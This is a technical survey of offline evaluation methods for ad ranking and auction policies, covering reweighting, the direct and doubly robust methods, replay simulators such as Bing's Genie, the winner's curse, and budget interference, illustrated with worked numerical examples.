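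Rankings make the gap larger. If a system always puts three items in the same order, five of the six possible orders have no support, as *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) illustrates. Researchers have proposed repairs for missing support, but according to *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026), several recent ones can't handle a fully deterministic log or an entirely new action.

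The remaining options either use another source of randomness or predict the outcomes missing from the log, as many teams do with outcome models. Strehl and colleagues use changes in the old policy over time. If a system always showed ad A on Monday and ad B on Tuesday, with equal traffic, an analyst can treat it as having chosen each ad with a probability of one half. This works if the two days' users were alike, but if Tuesday was the first day of a sale, the day is a confounder.

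Guha and Pathak study auctions in which the actions are payments, and they give weight to records in which the old payment was close to the new one. They had results from past A/B tests of policy X against Z and of Y against Z. They estimated how Y would have done in place of X in the first test, and this correctly predicted the direction of the differences in the second. But the approach needs a sensible measure of closeness, and two different ads, unlike two payments, have no natural distance between them.

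Yeom and colleagues instead use the variation in competing ads. At the South Korean internet company NAVER, they modelled how high the best competing score tends to be and used this to approximate each ad's propensity. Over a two-week A/B test of two click-prediction models, their estimates had the right direction 92.9% of the time, which fits 13 of 14 days, compared with 78.6%, or 11 of 14, for a simpler version. This is promising, but comes from a single pair of models. In a simulation, both versions got the direction right for all six new policies, but all six were better than the old one, so always predicting an improvement would have done just as well.

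These approximate propensities don't come from a random draw. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their model uses only the ads' scores and leaves out details such as ad type and user attributes. If competition is stronger on searches by people ready to buy, the user's intention affects both an ad's chance of winning and its chance of a click, which is the same kind of confounding as in the Bing table.

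## Predicting outcomes the log never recorded

Yeom and colleagues approximated propensities by modelling the auction alone, but in many large ad systems the auction is only one of several steps that decide which ad appears. Radwan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) list others in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Ads Ranking Models through Domain Adaptation*, including further ranking models, the selection of ads and ordinary posts for a feed, the publisher's rules and the app on the user's device. Campaign budgets also affect which ad appears. Malmir, Nassif and colleagues (2026) point out in *Impression Share Prediction* that a ranking model can predict clicks more accurately and still move views from valuable kinds of ad to less valuable ones, because later steps limit what each campaign can show.

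An ad's propensity would be its chance of getting through all these steps. But many of them involve no random draw, and the log often doesn't record what they did. Without propensities, a team can still train a model to predict the missing outcomes.

### The direct method

In the *direct method*, an analyst trains a model on the log to predict the outcome, such as a click, from the request and the ad. The analyst then replays the new policy and averages the model's predictions for the ads it chooses. Write x for a request, π(x) for the ad the new policy would choose and r̂(x, a) for the predicted chance of a click on ad a. The estimate is the

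average of r̂(x, π(x)) over the logged requests.

Predicting unrecorded outcomes requires no propensities, but the answer can depend on assumptions that we can't check against the log. Suppose the old policy always showed a shoe ad on sports pages and a bank ad on news pages. The log has 600 visits to sports pages with 60 clicks (10%) and 400 visits to news pages with 8 clicks (2%). The new policy would show the shoe ad on every page.

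A model that assumes clicks depend only on the ad predicts a 10% click rate on both kinds of page, so the estimate for the new policy is 0.10 clicks per visit. A model that assumes clicks depend only on the page predicts 2% on news pages, so the estimate is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.068, the same as the old policy's rate. Both models fit the log perfectly, but the first forecasts a 47% gain and the second forecasts none.

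Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that the analyst usually trains the model without considering the new policy, so the model may be most accurate for ads that the new policy would rarely show. Direct-method estimates tend to vary less from one log to another than reweighted ones, but they are more often wrong in a consistent direction.

One way to rely less on a model is to have it predict only part of the outcome. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* uses a model to predict clicks but relies on recorded data for the purchases that follow. If a product has a 20% chance of a click under the old ranking and 48% under the new one, each recorded purchase of it counts 2.4 times. This assumes that once people click, their decision to buy doesn't depend on what else was on the page. If the outcome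 is the click itself, the estimate again depends entirely on the click model.

### The doubly robust correction

When the log does contain some of the new policy's choices, an analyst can compare the model's predictions with what really happened and correct the estimate. The *doubly robust* estimate is the

average of r̂(x, π(x)) + (π / e) × (y − r̂(x, a)),

where a is the ad in the record, y is the recorded outcome and π / e is the weight used in inverse propensity weighting.

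In the earlier example, the new policy always shows ad B, which came up 120 times in 1,000 records and got 10 clicks. Reweighting gave an estimated click rate of 0.10, while B's observed rate was 0.083. If a model predicts a rate of 0.05 for B, that implies 6 clicks from 120 views, which is 4 too few. Each of these records has a weight of 10, so the correction is 4 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.04 and the estimate is 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. If a better model predicts 0.08, that implies 9.6 clicks, so the correction is 0.004 and the estimate is 0.08 + 0.004 = 0.084.

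The method is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the propensities are right. Dudík and colleagues prove that if both are somewhat wrong, the bias is the average product of the two errors, which is usually small. Suppose the true click rate is 0.08, the model predicts 0.10, and the logged propensity is 0.10 when the true one is 0.09. On average, the direct method gives 0.10, reweighting gives 0.072, and the doubly robust method gives 0.082.

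The correction can't help where the log has no relevant records. Nobody saw the shoes on a news page, so the estimate for those pages is whatever the model predicts. The correction also does little to reduce the error caused by the randomness of clicks, because even a perfect model can predict only the chance of a click. The paper's variance formula implies that a perfect model would narrow the margin of error for ad B by only about 4% if the true click rate were 8%.

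### Training on the records that matter

Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, a paper from Meta, use a classifier both to replace the missing propensities and to make the click model more accurate for the ads that new policies would choose. The procedure compares several candidate policies at once:

1. Each candidate chooses an ad for every logged request.
2. A classifier learns to predict, from the user and the ad, whether the old policy or one of the candidates made the choice.
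3. The classifier's probabilities give a weight for each logged record. If it gives 10% to the old policy and 30% to a candidate, that candidate makes this choice about three times as often, so the ratio is 3. The weight is the average ratio over all candidates, up to a cap.
4. The analyst trains one click model on the weighted log and uses it to apply the direct method to every candidate.

Each candidate's ratio can also stand in for π / e, so the same classifier makes reweighting and the doubly robust correction possible.

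### Choices with little precedent

The weights can only emphasise records already in the log. Malmir and colleagues therefore measure each candidate's *cold-start mass*, the share of its choices that the old policy had a low probability of making. In their simulation, low means below 0.1.

They prove that, with high probability, the error in a candidate's estimated click rate is at most the sum of three terms:

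- **Overlap error** is the click model's error on choices above the threshold, averaged over all the candidate's choices, with the others counted as zero.
- **Cold-start mass** enters in full because a predicted probability can be wrong by at most 1.
- **Replay error** comes from using a limited number of requests. For N candidates, m requests and a failure probability of δ, it is √(log(2N/δ) / 2m). With 6 candidates, 20,000 requests and a δ of 5%, this is about 0.012.

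Replaying more requests reduces the replay error. More training data reduces the overlap error if the click model is flexible enough and the weights are accurate. But more traffic from the old policy mostly repeats the choices that policy already makes. In the example with shoes and a bank, the cold-start mass would still be 40% after a billion visits, because no visitor to a news page would have seen the shoes.

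Lowering the threshold shrinks the cold-start mass but moves rarer choices into the overlap term. The click model has few examples of these choices, and its average error on the candidate's choices can be up to 1/threshold times its average error on the log.

A threshold of 0.1 also includes many choices that the old policy did make. With six candidates, the classifier compares seven policies, and the probability it gives the old policy falls below 0.1 once the candidates, on average, make a choice more than 1.5 times as often as the old policy does. If the threshold stays fixed, adding another candidate can raise the existing candidates' cold-start mass but never lower it, even though those candidates and the log haven't changed.

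### A simulation with known answers

Malmir and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation where they knew the true value of every policy. Each trial had 70,000 logged requests, and for each request a policy chose one of 10 ads. The trials compared up to six candidate policies, which ranged from about 5% worse than the old policy to 20% better. The team ran 350 trials and grouped them by how much the candidates' choices overlapped with the log. The table gives the share of trials in which each method picked the best candidate.

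| Method | Low overlap | Medium overlap | High overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 60% | 65% | 71% |
| Direct method, unweighted training | 67% | 87% | 96% |
| Direct method, weighted training | 81% | 91% | 98% |
| Direct method, one weighted model per candidate | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| Doubly robust, unweighted training | 82% | 93% | 100% |
| Doubly robust, weighted training | 90% | 95% | 99% |

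Weighted training helped most at low overlap, where the ordinary click model had the least relevant data, and had little left to improve at high overlap.

The simulated log unrealistically recorded each ad's exact chance of a click instead of whether someone clicked. This removes the randomness that even a perfect model can't predict, so the success rates would probably be lower with real clicks. But the doubly robust method's advantage doesn't depend entirely on this simplification. Qiao, Malmir and colleagues used random yes-or-no outcomes in *A Simulation Framework for Off-Policy Evaluation of Ranking Models*, and the doubly robust method with weighted training again had the lowest error.

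Another test in *Beyond IPS* shows how the diagnostics can mislead. The team hid the ads' features from the classifier, so it could no longer tell the policies apart and gave every record the same weight. The effective sample size rose from 59% of the log to 100%, which looks like perfect overlap, but the best method's success rate fell from 94% to 84% over all trials. A high effective sample size is reassuring only if the classifier has enough information to distinguish the policies.

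### Five candidates on live traffic

The team's production test used data from a Meta A/B test in which the old policy and five candidates had each served a share of live traffic. They repeated the offline estimates on 50 random subsamples of the data and compared them with the observed click rates. Choosing at random would find the best candidate 20% of the time.

| Method | Picked the best candidate | Clicks lost per 1,000 views by the choice | Average error in click rate, lowest to highest of the five candidates |
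|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 24% | 8.1 | 1.9% to 7.3% |
| Direct method, unweighted training | 36% | 2.7 | 13.3% to 15.2% |
| Direct method, weighted training | 40% | 2.4 | 10.9% to 12.2% |
| Direct method, one weighted model per candidate | 24% | 6.8 | 10.5% to 13.4% |
| Doubly robust, unweighted training | 38% | 2.3 | 1.9% to 2.5% |
| Doubly robust, weighted training | 44% | 2.3 | 2.0% to 2.8% |

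Reweighting estimated every candidate's click rate more accurately than the direct method did, but it was much worse at choosing between candidates. The errors in the last column may explain why. The direct method with weighted training was wrong by a similar amount for all five candidates, and if those errors were in the same direction, they would largely cancel when the candidates are compared. Reweighting was nearly right for two candidates but about 7% off for the other three.

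Suppose two candidates have true click rates of 5.0% and 5.2%. A model that overestimates both by 10% gives 5.5% and 5.72%, which ranks them correctly. A model that is exact for the first and 7% too low for the second gives 5.0% and 4.84%, which reverses the order. A team can therefore choose between candidates using inaccurate values if the errors are similar across them, but it needs accurate values to forecast revenue.

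Radwan and colleagues had already designed their training with this in mind. They try to make the ratio of estimated to real gain similar for all candidates. If the estimates overstate every gain by half, the candidates are still ranked correctly.

Estimating the difference between two policies directly has a similar advantage. In *Δ-OPE*, Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024) note that companies decide whether to launch a policy by comparing it with the current one, and that two estimates from the same log often share much of their noise. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.010 and their correlation is 0.9, the difference has a standard error of about 0.0045, compared with 0.014 if the estimates were independent.

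The best method's 44% success rate in production is only weak evidence that it is better than the others. It succeeded in 22 of the 50 subsamples, against 19 for the doubly robust method with unweighted training, and all the subsamples come from one A/B test. The results of such a comparison can also depend on which candidate policies are included. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), a benchmark of methods for deciding whom to treat on a limited budget, model-based methods were better at picking the best policy, but their lead was smaller by a factor of 1.9 to 5.3 when there were six or seven competitive candidates instead of three.

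Malmir and colleagues describe the production candidates as nearly tied. Under the direct method with weighted training, the estimated winner led the runner-up by only 0.15% on average, and their order reversed in 24 of the 50 subsamples. The observed click rates seem to have differed by more than this. The method picked a wrong candidate in 60% of subsamples, with an average loss of about 4 clicks per 1,000 views. That is a relative difference of at least 0.4% at any click rate, and 4% at a click rate of 10%. Some of the difference may be chance variation in the observed rates, but a near tie between estimates doesn't show that the candidates are equally good.

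### When to run a live test

The paper also gives a rule for when to trust the offline choice. The *regret* of a choice is the value lost by picking it instead of the best candidate. Regret is at most twice the largest estimation error, because the chosen candidate's estimate may be too high and the best candidate's too low. With unlimited data and accurate models and weights, only the cold-start term of that error remains. The team sets the largest regret it will accept and uses the offline choice if twice the largest cold-start mass is within that limit. Otherwise, it tests the candidates live.

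The paper's simulation suggests that this rule is far too cautious to be practical. Even at high overlap, the average estimated cold-start mass was 12%, so the rule could guarantee only a regret of at most about 0.24 clicks per view. The best method's actual regret averaged less than 0.0001. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.001, the largest cold-start mass would have to be 0.05% or less. The classifier can't measure it that precisely, since its estimates in the simulation were off by 16 percentage points on average.

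Malmir and colleagues acknowledge other limits. With finite data, a team has to use the full error bound, which includes quantities that depend on the unknown true click rates. The rule also assumes that the team can replay every candidate, and that the chance that a given user clicks a given ad doesn't depend on which policy chose it. They have not tested the rule on live traffic. They also did not apply it to the five production candidates, for which they recommend a live test because the top two were too close to separate.

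Many teams use offline estimates to choose a shortlist for live tests. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2023) shows that the other policies on the shortlist matter as well as the best one. In its example, two estimation methods have the same average error, rank the candidates equally well and put the best one first. But one underestimates good candidates and the other overestimates bad ones, so the second method's shortlist exposes more users to bad policies during the live test. The paper proposes scoring a method by dividing the gain from the best policy on its shortlist by the spread of the shortlisted policies' true values, which lowers the score if the shortlist mixes good policies with bad ones.

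A shortlist can also leave out a good candidate. Yeom and colleagues report that one model at NAVER never reached a live test because its offline score was low, so nobody can check whether that score was correct.

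## How faithfully a simulator reproduces the production system

The direct method needs a trained model to predict everything that happens after a policy picks an ad. A platform can instead rerun its own software on the logged requests and use a trained model only to predict users' clicks. The results then depend on the simulator's *fidelity*, which is how closely it reproduces the production system.

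### Replaying the unchanged policy

The basic test of fidelity is to replay the policy that produced the log. The simulator should return the same ads as the log, in the same positions and at the same prices. If it doesn't, its forecast for a changed policy will mix the effect of the change with the simulator's errors. Language model developers can run a similar test by replaying chats with the model that originally answered them, as OpenAI has done.

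*Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (Schultzberg and Ottens, 2024) describes this test for search at Spotify. It adds that repeated replays of the same input should give the same result, and suggests two measures of similarity. The Jaccard index divides the number of items that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. If production returned songs A, B, C and D, and the replay returns A, B, C and E, the index is 3/5. The index ignores order, so a replay that returned D, C, B, A would score 1. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order and would be −1 for that replay.

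Large systems often fail the test because many models and business rules together decide what a user sees. Engineers retrain the models, and content changes, so some of the original inputs may no longer exist. Shadow running avoids this problem, but only for candidates that already exist when the requests arrive.

A simulator can pass the test of reproducing the old policy's results and still be wrong about a new policy. Suppose a log keeps only the ads that cleared the reserve price. Replaying the log with the old reserve reproduces every page exactly. A lower reserve should let in more ads, but the simulator can't add them because the log doesn't contain them. The test also doesn't check predicted clicks on pages that the old policy never produced, or how people react to a change.

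The replayed old policy is also useful as a baseline. *PEAR* runs the old and new policies on the same requests and compares their results on each one, so errors that affect both equally cancel out.

### Rerunning Bing's auctions

Bayir, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Genie*, describe a simulator that Microsoft used to tune Bing's ad system, with more than 10,000 jobs a year. Each job has five steps:

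1. Genie rebuilds the inputs to the auction software from logs of ads, auction parameters and page layouts.
2. It trains a model on logged clicks.
3. For each request, it changes a setting and runs the production auction code, which returns a new page of ads with their prices.
4. The click model predicts the chance of a click on each ad.
5. Genie adds up revenue, clicks and other metrics over all requests.

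If a new page has two ads with predicted click rates of 10% and 4%, and prices of $1.00 and $0.50 per click, its expected revenue is 12 cents. Genie repeats steps 3 and 4 for each setting it compares, and keeps users' searches and advertisers' bids as logged.

In January 2018, Genie converted over 99% of logged requests into the format the auction code needs, and replayed over 99% of the converted requests correctly. Both rates held for PCs, mobiles and tablets. The second rate excludes requests that failed conversion, so together the two guarantee correct replay for only about 98% of all requests. The paper doesn't break down the failures, which would matter if they were concentrated among the requests a policy change affects.

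Rerunning the code has an advantage over reweighting when other teams keep changing the system. If someone updates another part of the auction halfway through a randomised experiment, the earlier outcomes reflect the old system, and the analyst may have to start collecting data again. Genie can instead rerun the earlier requests with the update in place.

### Keeping the code in step

An earlier version of the paper, *Genie* (Bayir, Xu and colleagues, 2018), describes keeping the live and replay code equivalent as the biggest challenge in maintaining the simulator. The live system must answer each search quickly, while the replay system must process huge amounts of data, so they need different code around the auction itself. If the two versions start to behave differently, the replay stops matching the log.

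The team therefore moved all the logic for choosing and placing ads into libraries that both systems share. Any change to how the live system calls those libraries triggers extra tests.

After a major update, the software may also fail to run on requests logged before the change. Bing's developers therefore put new logic behind a switch and leave the old logic in place, so the simulator can replay older requests with the switch off and newer ones with it on.

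### Forecasts against live tests

Bayir and colleagues compared Genie with reweighting, also called importance sampling, over five rounds of tuning in April and May 2018. In each round, they used reweighting on randomised logs to choose new settings, then measured their effect in an A/B test. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the forecast and measured changes. Ad density is the number of ads above the search results per page.

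| Forecast | Revenue | Ad density | Clicks | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, earlier logs | 1.27 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 1.14 |
| Genie, earlier logs | 1.16 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Reweighting, logs from the test period | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Genie, logs from the test period | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

Only the first two rows are true forecasts, since logs from the test period don't exist before the test. Genie did best on ad density and price per click, which depend heavily on the auction code. The methods were about equally accurate for clicks and revenue, where users' behaviour matters more. With only five rounds and no margins of error, the smaller differences could easily be chance. The A/B results are also noisy, so not all of the error comes from the forecasts.

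Genie can also forecast the effect of a policy that has never run live and has no randomised log. In one test, the team used it to jointly tune new models from several groups at Bing, then ran the chosen settings live for three days.

| | Revenue | Clicks | Ad density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live A/B test | +1.60% | +0.14% | +4.74% |
| Genie, logs from the same days | +1.73% | +0.07% | +5.13% |
| Genie, logs from the week before | +1.81% | +0.04% | +5.33% |

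Genie forecast the direction of every change correctly. It overstated the changes in revenue and ad density by about an eighth with logs from the week before, and by about a twelfth with logs from the same days. This is a good result for a new policy, but it comes from a single test.

The average errors from the five rounds are large compared with the gains that companies now look for. *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings* (2026) reports that a new way to rank ads on a shopping site raised two measures of ad revenue by 0.43% and 1.24% in a live test. If a simulator's revenue forecasts are typically wrong by 1.16 points, a forecast gain of 1% doesn't reliably show whether revenue will rise or fall. A company could still use the simulator to rule out a change with a forecast loss of 5%.

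### When a change alters what the click model sees

Bayir and colleagues checked Genie's click model on held-out records from the same week as the training data, so the check covered only the kinds of page that Bing was already showing. Bing usually gives the most relevant ads the best positions. A model trained on its logs may therefore attribute clicks to an ad's position when the real reason was its relevance. Such an error does little harm until a new layout gives prominent positions to less relevant ads.

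In *Causal Transfer Random Forest*, Zeng, Bayir and colleagues (2020) tried three click models in a simulator of this type at Bing. They compared the forecasts with two A/B tests from May 2019, which they picked from ten cases because the changes they tested altered the click model's inputs the most. The table gives each error as a share of the live change in clicks.

| Click model | More room for text ads | New layout for shopping ads |
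|---|---|---|
| Probit model, Genie's usual type | 35% | 35% |
| Random forest trained on ordinary logs | 12% | 58% |
| Random forest that also uses randomised logs | 2% | 23% |

If clicks really rose by 2%, a forecast with a 35% error would be 1.3% or 2.7%. The unchanged-policy test would not have revealed any of these errors, because it compares the ads on the page, not the predicted clicks.

The randomised logs came from less than 1% of traffic, where Bing shuffled the ads and chose the layout at random. The best model used these logs to learn which features to split the data on, then used all the logs to estimate the click rate in each resulting group. Randomising costs revenue and shows people less relevant ads, but a small amount made the simulator much more accurate in both cases.

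### The best of many candidates

Teams usually replay more than one setting, and one tuning job at Bing covered about 2,000. The setting with the highest forecast probably leads partly because its forecast erred upward, so that forecast is too high on average, even if the errors average zero over all settings. Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse, and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses the same name.

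*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the overstatement. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' forecasts and r the share of their variance that comes from real differences. Let κ be the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, where K is the number of candidates. If the candidates share no common error, the best forecast is too high by an average of

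(1 − r) × s × κ.

Suppose the true gains of 20 settings average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Then s is √(0.25 + 1) = 1.12, r is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, and κ is 1.87. On average, the highest forecast gain is 2.1%, but the true gain of that setting is only 0.4%. With 100 settings, the highest forecast gain rises to 2.8% and the true gain to 0.6%. The search finds a better setting than average, but most of the forecast gain is error.

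The Bing comparison may have put reweighting at a disadvantage, because the team had used reweighting to choose the settings. Its forecasts from the earlier logs were therefore especially likely to include errors that favoured those settings. With logs from the test period, which had played no part in the choice, Genie's lead on revenue shrank from 0.11 points to 0.02.

One remedy is to replay the winner on a second log that the team didn't use for tuning. The separation has to be complete. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, the overstatement got worse when the outcome model was trained on separate records but the policy was still scored on the records used to tune it. Statistical corrections are another option, but *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that they can make an estimate too noisy for a company to tell whether the winner is worth deploying.

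A second log removes errors due to chance in the first, but not errors built into the simulator. If the click model overstates the effect of position, the search will favour settings that put more ads at the top, and replaying another week will repeat the mistake. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that a search can exploit the errors of even a highly accurate model. It therefore evaluates the chosen policy on real outcomes that were not used in the search, reweighted to match that policy. This requires a log in which every action the policy might take had some chance of being taken.

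### Tuning up to a limit

Suppose Bing wants as much revenue as possible but won't let ad density rise by more than 5%. If more ads bring more revenue, the search over settings will choose one that raises ad density by exactly 5% in replay. If the replay's errors are symmetric around zero, the live rise will exceed the limit about half the time. Lam and Qian (2019), in *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty*, explain that any search that checks a limit using estimates has this problem and therefore needs a safety margin.

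Genie's average error for ad density was 0.32 points with earlier logs. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.40. Reducing the chance of a breach to 5% requires a margin of 1.645 × 0.40 = 0.66 points, so the team should aim for a replayed rise of 4.34%. In the new-policy test, revenue rose by about 0.34 points for each point of ad density. At that rate, the margin costs about 0.22% of revenue.

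More limits make a breach more likely. If a setting sits exactly on three limits and the errors are independent, it has a one-in-eight chance of meeting all three live. With a 5% margin on each limit, the chance of meeting all three is about 86%.

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because a search is more likely to choose settings whose ad density the simulator underestimates. Suppose two settings would each raise ad density by 5.3%, but the replay estimates 4.9% for one and 5.6% for the other. The search rejects the second and may choose the first, which breaks the limit. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016) warns that choices close to an estimated limit can be very likely to break the real one.

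A margin large enough to cover every possible setting could be very conservative. Lam and Qian instead split the data in two. They use the first part to find the best setting for each of several margins, and the second to pick the best of these that meets the limit with the required confidence. Like using a second log, this protects against errors due to chance but not against a biased simulator.

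Bias was the main problem at Facebook. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (Letham and Bakshy, 2019) compared a replay simulator with live tests of the News Feed, evaluating 20 policies both ways in each experiment. The simulated and live results were correlated, but the gaps between them grew as policies moved further from the existing one, and the simulator generally overestimated the size of effects. A simulator that doubles every effect would reject any policy that uses more than half of the permitted change. Similarly, with a 5% limit on increases in ad density, Genie's forecast of 5.33% would have ruled out a policy that actually raised it by only 4.74%.

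The simulator's bias depended on which parameters were being tuned, so Letham and Bakshy couldn't apply one fixed correction. Instead, they fitted a single statistical model to many simulator runs and a small number of live tests. The model estimates how the two are related in each experiment, so the team can try many parameter settings in the simulator and use the live results to correct the forecasts.

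### Newer simulators

*Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids simulating users by applying the matching method from Yahoo to randomised logs. The policy it tests decides whether to look for shopping posts to show with a request. In a small share of traffic, Pinterest made this decision by a virtual coin toss. Six versions of the policy cut the number of searches for shopping posts by 37% to 77%, and the forecasts were within 1.1 percentage points of the live results. Forecasts of the change in views were within 1.2 points, but that is a large error when the change is small. For the mildest version, the forecast was a 3.3% fall in views and the live result was a 2.3% fall.

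Hou and colleagues consider replay nearly exact for quantities that the policy directly controls. For clicks, they consider it reliable for predicting the direction of a change, and for whole sessions, mainly a guide to trends. The significant gains in their site-wide session metrics were only 0.21% to 0.46%, so the team still needed a live test to confirm them.

Other teams now use language models to simulate users. *UserArena* (2026) compares several simulators with one A/B test of two ranking policies on a shopping site. The closest simulator reproduced 71% of the live change in click rate. Several others reproduced less than 30%, while the general-purpose models GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna overestimated the change. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026), a simulator correctly predicted the direction of 70% of 67 marketing results. But it tended to predict improvements, and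 most of the real results were improvements, so the 70% is weak evidence that it can tell good changes from bad ones.

Criteo built a simulator for its bidding software that generates artificial auctions from statistical models fitted to its data, instead of replaying individual auctions. Like iPinYou, Criteo has no click data for auctions it lost, and replaying only the ones it won would bias the results. Because the artificial auctions have no matching records in the log, the unchanged-policy test can compare only totals and patterns.

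An ad platform can log more than a bidder can. Uber's *Accelerating Advertising Optimization* (2023) describes a simulator for Uber Eats that uses logs of candidate ads and their bids, including ads that later ranking steps removed. The simulator can therefore bring back ads that lost under the old policy, but not those that the system filtered out at the earliest stage, because the logs lack them. A Yelp post (2026) describes a simulator that matches production code directly by including the production repositories for budgeting and billing. Engineers can write a change on a separate branch and run the replay on that branch.

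Uber reports that its forecasts closely matched live tests of reserve prices and budgets, but neither Uber nor Yelp gives error figures. Malmir and colleagues point out that such simulators work well when the auction and the steps after it are fully specified and stable. Yelp can rerun its own code, but it has to predict the results from partner ad networks that it doesn't control. Yelp also warns that relying too heavily on replay could favour changes that suit past data. Both simulators carry each campaign's spending forward, from auction to auction at Uber and from day to day at Yelp, so a change early in the replay can affect what the campaign can buy later.

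## Budgets and bidders that react to the change

Most auction replays hold bids and bidders fixed, which can make their forecasts wrong in two ways. Spending in one auction leaves less money for later ones, so a price change in the morning can alter who wins in the afternoon even if nobody changes a bid. Advertisers and their software may also bid differently in response to the new prices. With complete logs, a simulator can calculate the effect on budgets, but it can only predict how bidders will respond.

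### When a budget runs out early

Suppose a site sells 20 ad slots a day by second-price auction, with a reserve of 2. Campaign A bids 10 for every slot and has a daily budget of 80. Campaign B bids 6 in the afternoon only and has plenty of money. The seller then raises the morning reserve to 5.

| | Old reserve | New reserve, static replay | New reserve, with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | A buys 10 slots at 2 | A buys 10 slots at 5 | A buys 10 slots at 5 |
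| Afternoon | A buys 10 slots at 6 | A buys 10 slots at 6 | A buys 5 slots at 6, then B buys 5 at 2 |
| **Revenue** | **80** | **110** | **90** |

In the static replay, A spends 110 from a budget of 80. In reality, A runs out of money halfway through the afternoon, and B gets the last five slots at the reserve because nobody else is bidding. Revenue rises by 10 instead of 30. This is an example of *interference*, in which one request's treatment changes another's outcome.

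The gain of 10 comes entirely from B, because A was already spending its whole budget of 80 under the old reserve. More generally, if every advertiser already spends its whole budget, higher prices can't bring in more money and only reduce the number of slots each advertiser gets.

### Replaying budgets at scale

To get the right answer, a simulator can go through the log in order and subtract each payment from the winner's budget. Heymann (2025), in *Counterfactual simulations for large scale systems with burnout variables*, writes this as

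spending after auction n = spending after auction n − 1 + f(request n, campaigns still active),

where f is the auction rule and a campaign stops for good once it has spent its budget. The simulator can't run auction n until it knows which campaigns are still active, and that depends on every earlier auction. It therefore can't simply divide the log among many computers, which is how companies usually process logs of this size.

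Heymann's solution uses the fact that the list of active campaigns changes only when one of them runs out. Between those moments, the simulator can run the auctions in any order. The parallel version has four steps:

1. Start with every campaign active, and estimate how much each one spends per auction.
2. Work out which campaign will run out first, and after how many auctions.
3. Run all the auctions up to that point in parallel, then remove the campaign.
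4. Repeat with the remaining campaigns until the log ends.

Errors can build up, because removing one campaign at the wrong time changes what the others spend and when their budgets run out. Heymann proves a bound on the error that grows with (1 + γ)^K for K campaigns, where γ is an upper limit on how much any other campaign's spending can rise when one drops out, as a share of what the departing campaign was spending. With 100 campaigns, this factor is 2.7 if γ is 1%, but about 13,800 if γ is 10%. The bound is therefore useful when a market has many small campaigns, but not when a single rival takes over most of what a departing campaign was buying.

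The parallel version still needs a separate round each time a campaign runs out, which is too slow for a large platform. If the simulator had all the run-out times in advance, it could process the whole log in one parallel pass. Heymann's SORT2AGGREGATE estimates these times from a small sample of auctions. For each campaign, it estimates the share of the day that the campaign is active, starting at 100%. It includes the campaign in each sampled auction with a probability equal to that share. It then lowers the share if the campaign spent more than its average budget per auction, and raises it, up to 100%, if the campaign spent less. After many repetitions, the shares should settle at values that match the budgets.

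In the example, A would pay an average of 5.5 per slot, so this method predicts that its budget runs out after 80 / 5.5 ≈ 14.5 auctions, but it actually runs out after 15. The two differ because Heymann assumes that auctions come in random order, while here the cheaper ones all come first. The error would be larger if morning and afternoon prices differed more.

Heymann tested SORT2AGGREGATE on a million simulated auctions among 100 campaigns, about half of which ran out of money. Its estimates were close to the results of replaying every auction in order. A simpler shortcut, which replays a sample of the auctions in order and rescales the amounts, sometimes gave very poor estimates. In another test, Heymann used a day of advertisers' bids on about 1,000 Yahoo search terms to simulate a rise in traffic from 100,000 to 150,000 auctions with unchanged budgets. SORT2AGGREGATE predicted spending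 better than simply repeating the previous day's spending or increasing it by half.

Both tests held bids fixed and compared one simulation with another. They show that the shortcut can replace a slow replay, but not that either method would forecast real spending. In the model, past auctions affect later ones only by removing campaigns. Many platforms use *pacing* software, which lowers a campaign's bids or skips some auctions to make its budget last. The model can't represent such software if it keeps adjusting bids during the day.

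### How bidders respond to a reserve

In a second-price auction for a single slot, an advertiser with enough money does best to bid what the slot is worth, so holding its bids fixed is reasonable. But *Reserve Price Optimization for First Price Auctions* (2020) notes that all the major ad exchanges had by then moved to first-price auctions, in which winners pay their own bids. Bidders in these auctions *shade* their bids, offering less than the slot is worth to them. The exchange normally sends the reserve price with the request, so bidding software can react within the same auction. Suppose a bidder offers 60 for a slot worth 100. If the reserve rises to 70, the bidder may offer 70, but a replay with the logged bid would count the slot as unsold.

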